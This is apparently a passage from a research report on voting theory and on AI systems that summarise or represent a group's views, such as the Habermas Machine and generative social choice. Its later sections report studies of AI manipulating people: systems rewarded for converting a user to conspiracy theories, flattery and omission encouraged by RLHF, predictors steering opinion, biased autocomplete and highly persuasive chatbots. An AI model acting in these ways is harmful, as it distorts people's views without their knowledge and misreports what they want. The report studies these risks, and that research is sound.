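That conclusion is striking because none of the assumptions involves adding. To apply it, the council would have to find out how strongly each resident prefers one plan to another. Suppose each resident gives her favourite plan 1 and her least favourite 0, and the four who favour the sports hall give the park x. If the other three give their second choice 0.5 and all the weights are equal, the sports hall scores 4 and the park scores 4x + 2.5, so the park wins if x is above 0.375. The council could estimate x by asking the four what chance of getting the sports hall, with housing otherwise, would be as good to them as getting the park for certain.

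Residents' choices between gambles can't reveal the weights, though, because multiplying a resident's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten would change neither her choices nor W. The theorem shows that a group with suitable preferences acts as if it had weights, but it doesn't show what the weights ought to be. Setting everyone's scale from 0 to 1 and weighting them equally assumes that the difference between the best and worst plans matters equally to every resident, whether she will move away next year or has a bedroom overlooking the site.

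Sen also objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent choices between gambles, and adding them up might not add up wellbeing. It would not if, for example, a person's wellbeing rose with the square root of their utility. The claim that society should maximise total wellbeing therefore needs a separate premise, that the two scales match. Harsanyi's defenders think this premise is plausible, and point out that people compare each other's gains and losses all the time, for instance when deciding which child needs the larger bedroom. Sen didn't deny that such comparisons make sense. But totalling support scores in a program already involves such comparisons, usually by default, and the residents could reasonably ask what justifies them.

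### Majority judgments that contradict each other

Some consultations ask what people believe as well as what they want. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that this has an impossibility of its own. Their starting point is a puzzle from law. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, and all agree that he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it:

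| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority is not. It accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

List and Pettit showed that majority voting isn't the only rule with this fault. They considered a group judging two propositions, their conjunction and the negations of all three. No rule always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments if it accepts any combination of consistent individual judgments, gives everyone equal influence, and decides each proposition by applying the same function to people's votes on it. The court can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion, which makes the defendant liable,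 or by voting only on the conclusion, which clears him.

A will matrix has the same problem if its columns are logically connected. Suppose every resident thinks the town should build homes on the rail yard if and only if the town is short of homes and the yard is a suitable place for them. Majorities might agree with each of those two statements while a majority also rejects building there. A language model that turned these totals into a coherent paragraph would have to leave one of them out. Its summary would favour or oppose the housing depending on which total it omitted, and readers would be unable to tell that the model had made a choice.

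### Whether there is a popular will to report

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker concluded from these theorems that elections don't reveal what the people want, because there is no collective preference to reveal. He argued that if fair rules give different results from the same votes, the result is partly an artefact of the rule. Cycles also let whoever controls the agenda pick the winner, and because people can vote strategically, an observer can't tell from the votes whether a cycle existed. Riker still valued voting as a way to remove bad rulers, but his argument seems to undermine that too, since a vote to remove someone also depends on the rule and the alternatives on offer.

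In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined the historical cases in which Riker had claimed to find cycles, including congressional votes on slavery before the American Civil War, and argued that the evidence didn't support them. Cycles are also rare in studies of real preferences, and sensible voting rules usually agree. If all rankings were equally likely, a large electorate choosing among three options would have a cycle about 9% of the time, but real opinions aren't random in that way.

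Mackie's case that cycles are rare is strong for elections with a handful of candidates. It may not carry over to platforms that rank thousands of statements, or to reward models that rank any text a machine can produce, because in models that assume random preferences, the chance that no option beats all the others rises with the number of options. Voting rules can also disagree when there is no cycle, as they do for the seven residents.

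John Dryzek and Christian List, in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003), argued that discussion can change the preferences that go into the rule. People who talk an issue through may come to agree on what they disagree about, even if they still disagree. They may then be able to place the options on a line, such as from least to most expensive. If each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side, their preferences are *single-peaked*. With an odd number of voters, majority preferences then have no cycles, and the favourite of the voter in the middle beats every other option. List and colleagues (2013) compared people's rankings before and after organised discussions and found that the rankings moved closer to this pattern, mainly on issues that had received little public attention.

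A disused rail yard is probably such an issue, so a weekend of discussion might well rule out a cycle. Deliberation answers Riker's point about rules less well, because different voting rules could still choose different winners. The seven residents' preferences are already single-peaked if the plans are arranged in the order a, b, c. The middle resident's favourite is a, so majority voting elects a, but the Borda count elects b.

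Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn offered another reply in "Democracy and Social Choice" (1986). Votes may express judgments about what would be good for everyone, and a voting rule can then be more or less likely to find the right answer. Condorcet had worked out the basic case, in which voters choose independently between two options. If each voter has a 60% chance of choosing the better one, the majority is right 71% of the time with seven voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

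With three options, however, the best rule depends on how good the voters' judgment is, as Peyton Young showed in 1988. Suppose that one ranking of the plans is correct and that each resident's judgment on each pair is right with probability p, independently of the others. The seven residents make 21 such judgments. The two rankings that put a first agree with 14 and 9 of them, and the two that put b first agree with 13 and 12. If all the rankings were equally likely beforehand, then with t = p / (1 − p), a is more likely than b to be the best plan if

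t¹⁴ + t⁹ > t¹³ + t¹²

which holds when p is above about 0.594. Below that, b is the better bet. So someone who reads votes as evidence still has to take a view on how reliable the voters are before choosing between the sports hall and the park. It is also doubtful that there is a correct answer for them to find, if what divides the residents is whether they would rather play badminton or sit under a tree.

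Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, accept Riker's premise that the collective will is indeterminate but reject his conclusion. They think some representations of that will are reasonable. A reasonable representation responds to real changes in what people want, helps them understand themselves as a group, and can be wrong. Their position seems better than Riker's, because the results aren't arbitrary even though the ballots don't fully determine them. If all seven residents changed their minds and ranked the housing first, every rule discussed here would choose the housing.

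### What the seven ballots settle

Arrow's theorem rules out deriving a collective ranking from individual rankings without choosing a rule, if the collective ranking must always exist, respect unanimity, treat each pair of options separately and not be dictated by one person. Claim 4 is false in that sense, and better data or a better model won't make it true. But the ballots still rule out a lot. Six of the seven residents prefer the park to the housing, and no value of s between 0 and 1 in the scoring rule would elect the housing, so the council can report that the housing lost with little concern for which rule it used.

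Choosing between the sports hall and the park requires a reason to prefer one rule to another, and the council's goal can provide one. If the council wants as many residents as possible to get their first choice, it should count first choices. If it wants a plan that most of the town can live with, it might use the *proportional veto core*, which *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) recommends for selecting statements that express common ground. Under this rule, a group can veto an option if its share of the voters and the share of the options that all its members prefer to that option add up to more than 100%. The three residents who rank the sports hall last are 43% of the voters and prefer 67% of the plans to it, so they can veto it. The other four can veto the housing in the same way, which leaves the park.

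A bridging rule would need another justification, and so would a reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly contains a rule for making collective decisions. Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons have in effect adopted something close to the Borda count, often without considering the alternatives.

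The council can at least choose its voting rule before it sees the ballots, so that nobody can pick the rule to suit the result. It can also name the rule when it announces the winner. Residents could check the statement "The park won on a Borda count, and the sports hall had the most first choices", unlike "the town prefers plan B".

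## Systems that write a statement on behalf of a group

The rules that gave different results for the seven residents had only three plans to choose from. None could have picked a smaller park with forty flats along one side, because the council hadn't listed it. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, give the 2016 Brexit referendum as a real example. Voters could choose only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, so an arrangement in between couldn't win even if more people would have supported it.

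A language model can write options that nobody proposed, so the group no longer has to choose from a fixed list. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) say the model combines written opinions as a voting rule combines rankings, except that it can also write the winning option itself. Nobody has voted on a sentence the model has just written, and people can rank a handful of drafts but not hundreds, so these systems predict how each person would judge each draft. Lazar and Manuali count this as a separate role, in which the model represents the voters.

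A resident can't already have a preference about a new sentence that the system has just written. Her existing attitudes to green space and rents may determine how she reacts to it, or she may make up her mind as she reads.

### The Habermas Machine

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the best-known system of this kind in *Science* in October 2024. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of deliberative democracy. It works as follows:

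1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model trained for the task drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A *personalised reward model* reads each member's opinion alongside each draft and predicts how much she will like the draft. Her scores give a predicted ranking of the 16.
4. A voting rule called the *Schulze method* combines the predicted rankings, and the program keeps the winner. It produces four statements in this way.
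5. The members rank the four themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
6. The members write critiques of the winner. The model uses them to draft new statements, and the group votes again.

The reward model learns from rankings that participants gave earlier to statements on unrelated issues.

The Schulze method compares drafts two at a time and has a way of resolving cycles. Say nine people rank drafts x, y and z:

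| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | x | y | z |
| 3 | y | z | x |
| 2 | z | x | y |

Draft x beats y by 6 to 3, y beats z by 7 to 2, and z beats x by 5 to 4. The method ranks the drafts by comparing chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its narrowest victory. The chain from x through y to z has a strength of 6, while z's direct victory over x has a strength of only 5, so x ranks above z. Draft x also ranks above y and wins, because its direct victory over y has a strength of 6, while the only chain from y to x goes through z and has a strength of 5.

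Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators, and their views moved closer together during the process. Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the machine's statements left out dissenting views. They divided each group into a majority and a minority by members' initial answers, turned the opinions and the winning statement into embeddings, and estimated how much each opinion contributed to the winning statement. On average, minority opinions contributed meaningfully.

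These results are two years old and come from groups of about five people, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would work for a town. The convergence is also hard to interpret. Members may have learned from each other's reasons, or their views may have shifted towards the text in front of them, as bids in repeated auctions shifted towards the prices bidders had just seen.

The Habermas Machine comes closest to assuming prior preferences in step 3, where it scores new drafts using an opinion a member has already written. Step 6 doesn't depend on that assumption, because a member can read the group's statement, realise that she cares about something she hadn't mentioned, and say so, and the next round of drafts takes account of it. Most of the systems in this report have no such step.

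### Letting minorities veto a draft

In March 2026, Chooi and colleagues argued that the Schulze method is unsuitable for finding common ground because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. Tessler and colleagues chose the method because exact copies of a draft can't change the result, which is useful when a model keeps writing nearly the same thing. But suppose the model produces 99 neutral statements, which everyone regards as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If 51% of the group slightly prefer the insulting statement, it wins. This can happen even if minorities have influence on average across many experiments.

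Their alternative extends the proportional veto core, the rule that left only the park for the seven residents, to an unlimited supply of drafts. Let μ(S) be the probability that a statement from the model falls in a set S. A coalition T, out of n people, blocks a statement a if there is a set S such that

- every member of T prefers every statement in S to a, and
- μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

A larger tolerance ε makes blocking harder. In the example, the neutral statements have a probability of 0.99, so with ε = 0 any minority of more than 1% can block the insult. A statement's *critical ε* is the smallest tolerance at which no coalition can block it, so lower values mean better common ground.

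To find such a statement, their algorithm samples many drafts, picks a person at random, removes the draft she likes least, and repeats with another random person until one draft is left. The number of drafts it needs grows roughly with 1/ε² but doesn't depend on population size. For ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives about 10,800 drafts.

No resident will read 10,800 drafts to find the worst one, so in practice a model would have to predict her answer. With the same ε and chance of failure, 30 drafts are enough to include a good one, but Chooi and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/ε² samples to identify it reliably. These figures are for the worst case, and the method did well in tests with only 20 drafts and 20 voters.

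In those tests, a language model played 100 voters with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each and ranked all 100 statements from each voter's point of view. Each method saw a random 20 voters and 20 statements. These are the average critical ε values on abortion, for a mixed population and for one made up only of conservatives:

| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
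| Veto-based voting rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model writes a statement knowing only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model also reads the 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model reads descriptions of the 20 voters instead | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random choice from the 100 statements | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

For conservatives, a statement that the model wrote after reading 20 of theirs was worse common ground than one picked at random. Presumably the model's own estimate of what most people can accept skewed the statement. With mixed voters, the Schulze method scored 0.0108, more than ten times the veto rule's score. However, the veto rule is designed to do well on this measure, and 0.0108 is still low, as it corresponds to ignoring about 1% of the voters. All the voters were silicon samples, which tend to agree too much within groups. But the standard voting rules ranked in the same order on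 collections of real rankings, with Borda best, then Schulze, and plurality worst.

The guarantee also depends heavily on what the model tends to write. Suppose 90% of its drafts favour the park and 10% favour housing. With ε = 0, just over 10% of residents could block any housing statement by preferring all the park ones, while it would take more than 90% to block a park statement by preferring all the housing ones. The model's tendency to write about the park could therefore decide the outcome. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that people would have to find the distribution of drafts broadly acceptable, and suggest basing it on randomly chosen voters.

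Both approaches judge a draft only after the model has finished it. Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply social choice as the text is being written. Their program treats each next word or part of a word as a decision, and searches for a text that does as well as possible for whoever likes it least. They report that its statements suited the least satisfied person better than those of other methods, including the Habermas Machine.

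### Several statements instead of one

If half the town wants a park and half wants homes, a single statement that everyone accepts may have little content. *Generative Social Choice* (first released in 2023 and since accepted by the *Journal of the ACM*) produces a *slate* of k statements that can contradict each other. Each statement should represent an equal share of the population.

Fish and colleagues call their standard *balanced justified representation*. Let n be the number of people, and let uᵢ(α) be how well statement α captures person i's view. A slate W meets the standard if one can assign each person i to a statement ω(i) in W, with n/k people per statement (rounded up or down), so that there is no coalition S, statement α and level θ for which

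- |S| ≥ n/k,
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S, and
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S.

The statement α can be any text, including one that nobody has written. With 100 people and a slate of five, a group of 20 is large enough to deserve a statement. If all 20 would say that some text captures their view "excellently", at least one of them must be assigned to a statement that she rates that highly. This requirement protects more people in larger groups. If 60 people would all rate a text "excellently", at most 19 of them can be assigned to statements they rate lower, because 20 such people would violate the requirement.

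The process that meets this standard has four steps:

1. Find the statement that does best for the n/k people who like it most, judging it by the least satisfied of them.
2. Add it to the slate.
3. Assign those n/k people to it and set them aside.
4. Repeat with everyone who is left, until there are k statements.

To see why it works, suppose a forbidden coalition existed, and consider the first round in which the process set aside one of its members. The whole coalition was still present when that round began, so α was available, and at least n/k of the people remaining rated it at θ or higher. The process chose a statement at least as good as α by this measure, so everyone it set aside in that round, including the coalition member, rated the chosen statement at θ or higher. This contradicts the third condition.

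This proof relies on accurate predictions both to find the best possible text for the remaining people and to identify who likes it most. If either step makes mistakes, a coalition of 20 can go unrepresented and the theorem no longer applies.

The process also uses the same level θ for everyone. It doesn't need to know how much better "excellently" is than "well", but it assumes that each word means the same thing to different people. A resident who never calls anything excellent will look harder to satisfy than her neighbours. This assumption is a weaker form of the comparison between people needed to add up utilities.

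### When the predictions are wrong

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a sequel, replaced the all-or-nothing guarantee with one that weakens gradually. It also limited the total number of words instead of the number of statements. If a slate for n people can have B words in total, a statement of c words needs c × n/B supporters. For 1,000 residents and a limit of 100 words, a 20-word statement needs 200 supporters.

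When predictions are imperfect, a coalition can complain only if it is d times as large as this and its members' assigned statements fall more than b levels below θ. If d = 1.5 and b = 1, a complaint requires 300 residents who are more than one rating level worse off than they could have been. Boehmer and colleagues show how d and b grow as the model makes larger errors in scoring people, estimating support or using the word limit. They also prove that no process could do much better with the same errors. Their system, PROSE, needs only ordinary text from each person and did better than four alternatives on data from drug reviews and a Polis discussion.

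The word limit also helps show what "balanced" means. Suppose 90 of 100 residents want the park and ten want homes. A slate with ten words for each side gives every resident a statement they like, but suggests that the town is evenly divided. Under the balanced standard, the park's supporters would get 90 of the 100 words.

The council can know how the guarantee weakens without knowing how weak it is in a particular case. Researchers can measure errors in predicted ratings by asking people for their real ones, but they can't measure how far a statement falls short of the best possible one, because nobody can search every possible text.

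A model can also consider only a limited number of people's views at once. Fish and colleagues proved that if it can read only slightly fewer than n/k people's opinions at a time, where n is the number of people and k is the number of statements in the slate, no process can guarantee representation for every possible population. For a town of 20,000 and a slate of five, n/k is 4,000. Their proof uses a population in which every small set of people has a statement that only they like, which keeps the model from finding the popular statements. Real opinions are probably more regular. If they are, the model can work from random samples whose size doesn't depend on the town's population.

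### The abortion pilot

Fish and colleagues tested their process in August 2024 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They asked 100 Americans to write at length about abortion policy and to rate how well each of five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

To check the predictions, the researchers hid one of each person's five ratings and had GPT-4o predict it from the rest of that person's answers. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. This stayed above 83% when both ratings were for the same statement, so the model's accuracy didn't come only from recognising which statements were popular.

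Writing the statements was harder because GPT-4o couldn't reliably identify a group of people who might agree on something. A clustering program formed the groups instead, and the model wrote a statement for each. A separate test used 1,000 random groups of four and scored each statement by the satisfaction of the group's least satisfied member. The generated statement beat all four members' own statements 61% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. But the participants never saw the generated statements, so those satisfaction scores came from the same prediction method.

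The final slate did face real people. A new sample of 100 Americans rated its five statements along with five that GPT-4o had written directly after reading everyone's answers. The researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement on a slate so as to make the average rating as high as possible:

| | Full process | Written directly by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
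| Rated it "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Rated it below "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest coalition found against the slate | 5 | 9 |

A coalition would have needed 20 people to show that a slate was unrepresentative. The researchers could search for coalitions only around the ten statements that people had rated, so a larger coalition might exist around a statement that nobody rated. Choosing the assignments after seeing the ratings also makes both slates look better.

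The full process did slightly better in every row. Revel and Pénigaud take the similar ratings as a reason to ask how simple such a system could be. One argument for the full process is that it leaves a record of predicted ratings that people can inspect. Another is that the results for simulated conservatives suggest direct writing may fail when a group's views are unlike those the model predicts. Americans' views on abortion are well known, so this was probably an easy case for GPT-4o.

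Unlike the Habermas Machine, the process doesn't let people respond to a statement and revise their views. It treats each person's written answers as enough to determine how she would rate any text. As a check for important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on the slate and on each other's statements, and that the organisers adopt the slate only if no participant's statement reveals an unrepresented coalition. This check would use real votes instead of predictions, but even a few hundred statements would be too many for everyone to read.

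### Reflection without a will matrix

Both systems take in free text and then turn it into a table of predicted scores. Revel and Pénigaud doubt that such a table can represent a debate. It has no place for the reasons behind a score, or for two people who give the same score because they understand the question differently. Their proposed *AI Reflectors* would have two stages:

1. Each person writes an open-ended answer, and a language model prompts her to think further. It might ask for her reasons, offer a fact that counts against her view or describe the experience of somebody affected differently.
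2. A language model reads all the considered answers and writes a summary of what people agree on, where they can't be reconciled, and why.

In the rail yard case, a resident who writes "we need a park" might learn how long families wait for a flat, and reply that she would accept homes if the old trees stayed. The summary could then include this conditional view, which a vote on three plans would not have recorded. This design doesn't need claim 1, because people are expected to form part of their view during the first stage.

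The drawback of a Reflector without a matrix is that it has no predicted scores to check when the summary seems odd. Researchers could ask the model to trace its summary back to individual answers, but Revel and Pénigaud warn that models readily generate plausible but made-up justifications. They suggest having the model produce intermediate results instead, such as a map of the arguments, and testing it on deliberately lopsided sets of opinions to see whether it exaggerates the majority.

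The first stage has its own danger, since a model can steer people through the facts it mentions. A resident who hears about waiting lists may form a different opinion from one who hears about flooding. Revel and Pénigaud acknowledge this, and regard the whole design as a research programme rather than a finished system.

### Whether endorsement is evidence

The evidence for each of these systems is ultimately that people read its statement and say it speaks for them. A sceptic can reply that their agreement doesn't show they already held the view in the statement. The Swedish voters in the choice-blindness experiment defended answers that an experimenter had secretly altered. A well-written statement might win agreement in much the same way, by giving a resident with vague feelings about the rail yard something sensible to say.

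The abortion pilot provides some evidence against this. The same model wrote all ten statements in fluent prose, yet their average rating was only 2.74, compared with 5.31 for the statement each person was assigned from the main slate. Part of that gap comes from choosing the assignments afterwards, but people who were only judging the writing would have rated all ten highly. Something they already held evidently led them to reject most of the statements. However, many Americans have firm views on abortion, so the result may not carry over to questions people haven't thought about, which are the ones where choice blindness should worry the council most.

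People may also endorse a statement because it is vague. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines a consultation in which people disagree over whether to pay for rural clinics or urban hospitals, and the summary reports broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Both sides might sincerely accept that sentence. Nearly every resident could also endorse "the rail yard should serve the whole community", which favours none of the three plans. A system that searches for the most widely accepted text will tend to select such sentences unless its design prevents it. Partly for this reason, Fish and colleagues ask for statements that express a complete viewpoint.

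Revel and Pénigaud answer the sceptic differently. In their view, a collective statement gets its legitimacy from people's free judgment that it makes sense and that they can claim it as their own, so it doesn't have to match what they thought before. This is persuasive for a resident who had no view beforehand. If she reads a statement, understands what it would commit the town to, compares it with a good statement of the opposite view and still accepts it, it would be odd to tell her that it isn't hers. Her endorsement means much less if she saw only one statement, or one so vague that accepting it committed her to nothing.

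But endorsement can't be the only test, even on their own account, on which a reasonable representation of the collective will can be wrong. If it were, a summary that left out the tenants' main complaint would be correct as long as the tenants didn't notice the omission. To catch that mistake, someone would have to compare the summary with what the tenants had written before seeing it.

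## When reporting a preference changes it

Suppose the council publishes its summary a month before it decides what to do with the rail yard. Because residents can read the summary, it may change the preferences it describes. Some may join what they take to be the winning side, while others may give up or campaign harder.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was hopeless because any forecast with enough authority would change the behaviour it predicted. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, replied that a forecaster could allow for people's reaction to the forecast.

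*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the argument. Let r be the level of support that a forecast announces, and R(r) the level that results after people have read it. The forecast comes true if R(r) = r, and such an r is called a *fixed point*. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump, there must be at least one fixed point. The result can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%.

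More than one possible report may be accurate. Suppose some residents want the sports hall only if enough others do, because a hall that few people use would soon close. If the council reports support below 50%, then 35% of the town will support the hall, and otherwise 65% will. Reports of 35% and 65% would therefore both be accurate. A later vote would confirm whichever of these figures the council had published, so the council can't use accuracy to determine which one reflects what the town wants.

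Support jumps at 50% in this example, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a fixed point, though two exist. If support instead rose steadily from 35% to 65% as the reported figure went from 45% to 55%, a report of 50% would also come true, but small errors would grow with each new report. A report of 51% would produce 53% support, reporting 53% would produce 59%, and reporting 59% would produce 65%. If residents preferred to back the underdog, with 65% supporting the hall after a report below 50% and 35% otherwise, no report would be accurate.

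Finding a fixed point is also harder than proving that there is one. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. In Palacio-Vera's own model, some people do what they expect others to do and some do the opposite. If everyone is of the first kind and fully believes the forecaster, a published forecast can be correct even when no unpublished one could be, because the forecaster's credibility helps to create the result.

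The council might avoid this by polling residents before it publishes anything. If that poll finds 45% support for the hall, the report can't have influenced the figure, but the figure isn't obviously a better guide to what residents want. Someone who wants a hall only if her neighbours would use it has good reason to ask what they think, and the early poll records her answer before she has found out what they think.

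### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this problem into machine learning. One of their examples is a bank that predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In their framework, using a model with settings θ produces data with a distribution D(θ). The *performative risk* of the model is its average error on the data that it produces:

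PR(θ) = average error of model θ on data from D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average error on the data the first model produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's average error on the data it would itself produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the same two definitions.

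The difference matters for public opinion, as an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Suppose 62% of tenants and 38% of homeowners would support the housing if nobody published a forecast. The council publishes one for each group, and every four points by which a forecast departs from 50% move that group's support one point further in the same direction. A program scores each forecast by its average squared error, counting a supporter as 1 and an opponent as 0. For tenants, the results are:

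| Forecast | Predicted support | Support after publication | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 62% | 65% | 0.2284 |
| Stable | 66% | 66% | 0.2244 |
| Optimal | 74% | 68% | 0.2212 |

The figures for homeowners are the mirror image. The stable forecast comes true exactly. The optimal one exaggerates the division between the groups but has a lower average error, because it makes each group more united and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it *learning* when a model reduces error by fitting people as they are, and *steering* when it does so by moving them to where it predicts better. A developer whose only goal is to minimise long-run error may reward steering without intending to.

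Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. If the council reissued its forecast after each survey, its figure for tenants would go from 62% to 65%, then 65.75%, and settle at 66%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles at a single stable point when the error measure is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. When the reaction is stronger, as with the sports hall, the starting forecast can determine where retraining ends up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data people generate there give developers no reason to change the model. A platform whose predictions have stopped changing may therefore have found a forecast that sustains itself, rather than what people would have wanted without it.

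### Which version of a person to satisfy

An AI system that acts on people's preferences can also change them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what such a system should aim for. In their model, a person's reward function scores each thing the system does for her, and the system's actions can change that function.

Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who would rate the same content at +100, and leaving him alone would turn him back. If doing nothing always scores 0, three steps give these results:

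| Whose ratings count | Score for showing them three times | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | Do nothing |
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show them |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | Show them |

The second and third standards reward the system for converting Bob. The first looks safer only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he already believed them, the first standard would require the system to keep showing them to him, and to convert him again if he lost interest. His initial preferences would then prevent him from ever changing his mind.

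If the example were about piano lessons, which Bob dislikes now but would come to love, the numbers could be exactly the same as in the conspiracy theory case. Yet many people would think the system should encourage him. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make an influence seem desirable. No formula that uses only the scores could distinguish the two cases.

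A more cautious standard allows the system to act only if every version of Bob would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. That rules out the conspiracy theories but also the piano lessons. Another standard uses the preferences Bob would have developed without the system, which prevents the system from helping him develop better ones. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence in some cases or was too cautious to be practical. Making a system look only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because a misleading headline can attract a click immediately.

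They compare standard RLHF to judging by Bob's final ratings, because annotators rate a chatbot's answer after reading it. Training can then reward flattery or leaving out awkward facts. Training a system to write group statements that residents approve of would create a similar incentive. The system could win the tenants' approval by including their main complaint or by persuading them that it was minor, and both might get the same ratings.

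### How far reports and machines move opinion

Evidence on how published polls affect opinion goes back decades. In *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies*, David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra describe an experiment in which they told a diverse sample of Americans about different levels of public support for three policies. These figures affected participants' own attitudes, but the size of the effect depended on the issue. In another American survey experiment, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls, and that people who often discussed their vote with others were especially sensitive to the polls.

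Until France changed its voting rules, voters in some overseas territories voted after exit polls from the mainland had revealed the result. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton et al., 2015) uses this change to estimate that knowing the result reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who still voted more likely to back the expected winner. So a report can change a total by changing who takes part, even if nobody changes their mind.

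A report can also move people towards the trailing option. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, attribute shifts towards leading parties to mental shortcuts, and shifts towards trailing parties to concerns about fairness. These shifts can cancel out. If a report on the rail yard moved 5% of residents towards the park and another 5% away from it, support for the park would stay the same although one resident in ten had switched.

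AI systems that help people write their answers can influence their views before there is any result to publish. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and their answers to a later survey.

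That experiment used one topic and a GPT-3-era model, but later work found the effect more widely. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in which participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a 1-to-5 scale. Scientific American reports that participants tended not to notice the bias or their own change of mind, and that warning them about the assistant didn't reduce its effect.

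The experimenters made these assistants biased on purpose, whereas a council would presumably want a neutral one. But *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how such tools affect the way people form ideas, points out that any assistant has to choose which arguments and examples to suggest. If the council's online form offered to finish residents' sentences, it could shift their views on the rail yard while collecting them.

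Developers can also instruct an AI system to persuade people openly, in conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The effects below are in points on that scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic:

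| Persuader | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| AI systems | about 12.9 |

Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the type of persuader. In another experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

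The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the experimenters limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against AI, so a designer could reduce the effect by making a system write less. The role of length also makes the results harder to judge, because participants may have changed their minds after learning relevant facts or because they had no time to question so many claims.

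These systems had instructions to persuade, so the experiment shows what is possible rather than what happens in an ordinary consultation. Still, 15 minutes of text moved people's views on public policy by enough to decide many votes.

### Preferences that people hide

A report can also change what people say without changing what they want. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term *preference falsification* in 1987 and developed the idea in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). It means misrepresenting one's preference in public because of social pressure. If enough people do this, a policy that most of them dislike can appear popular.

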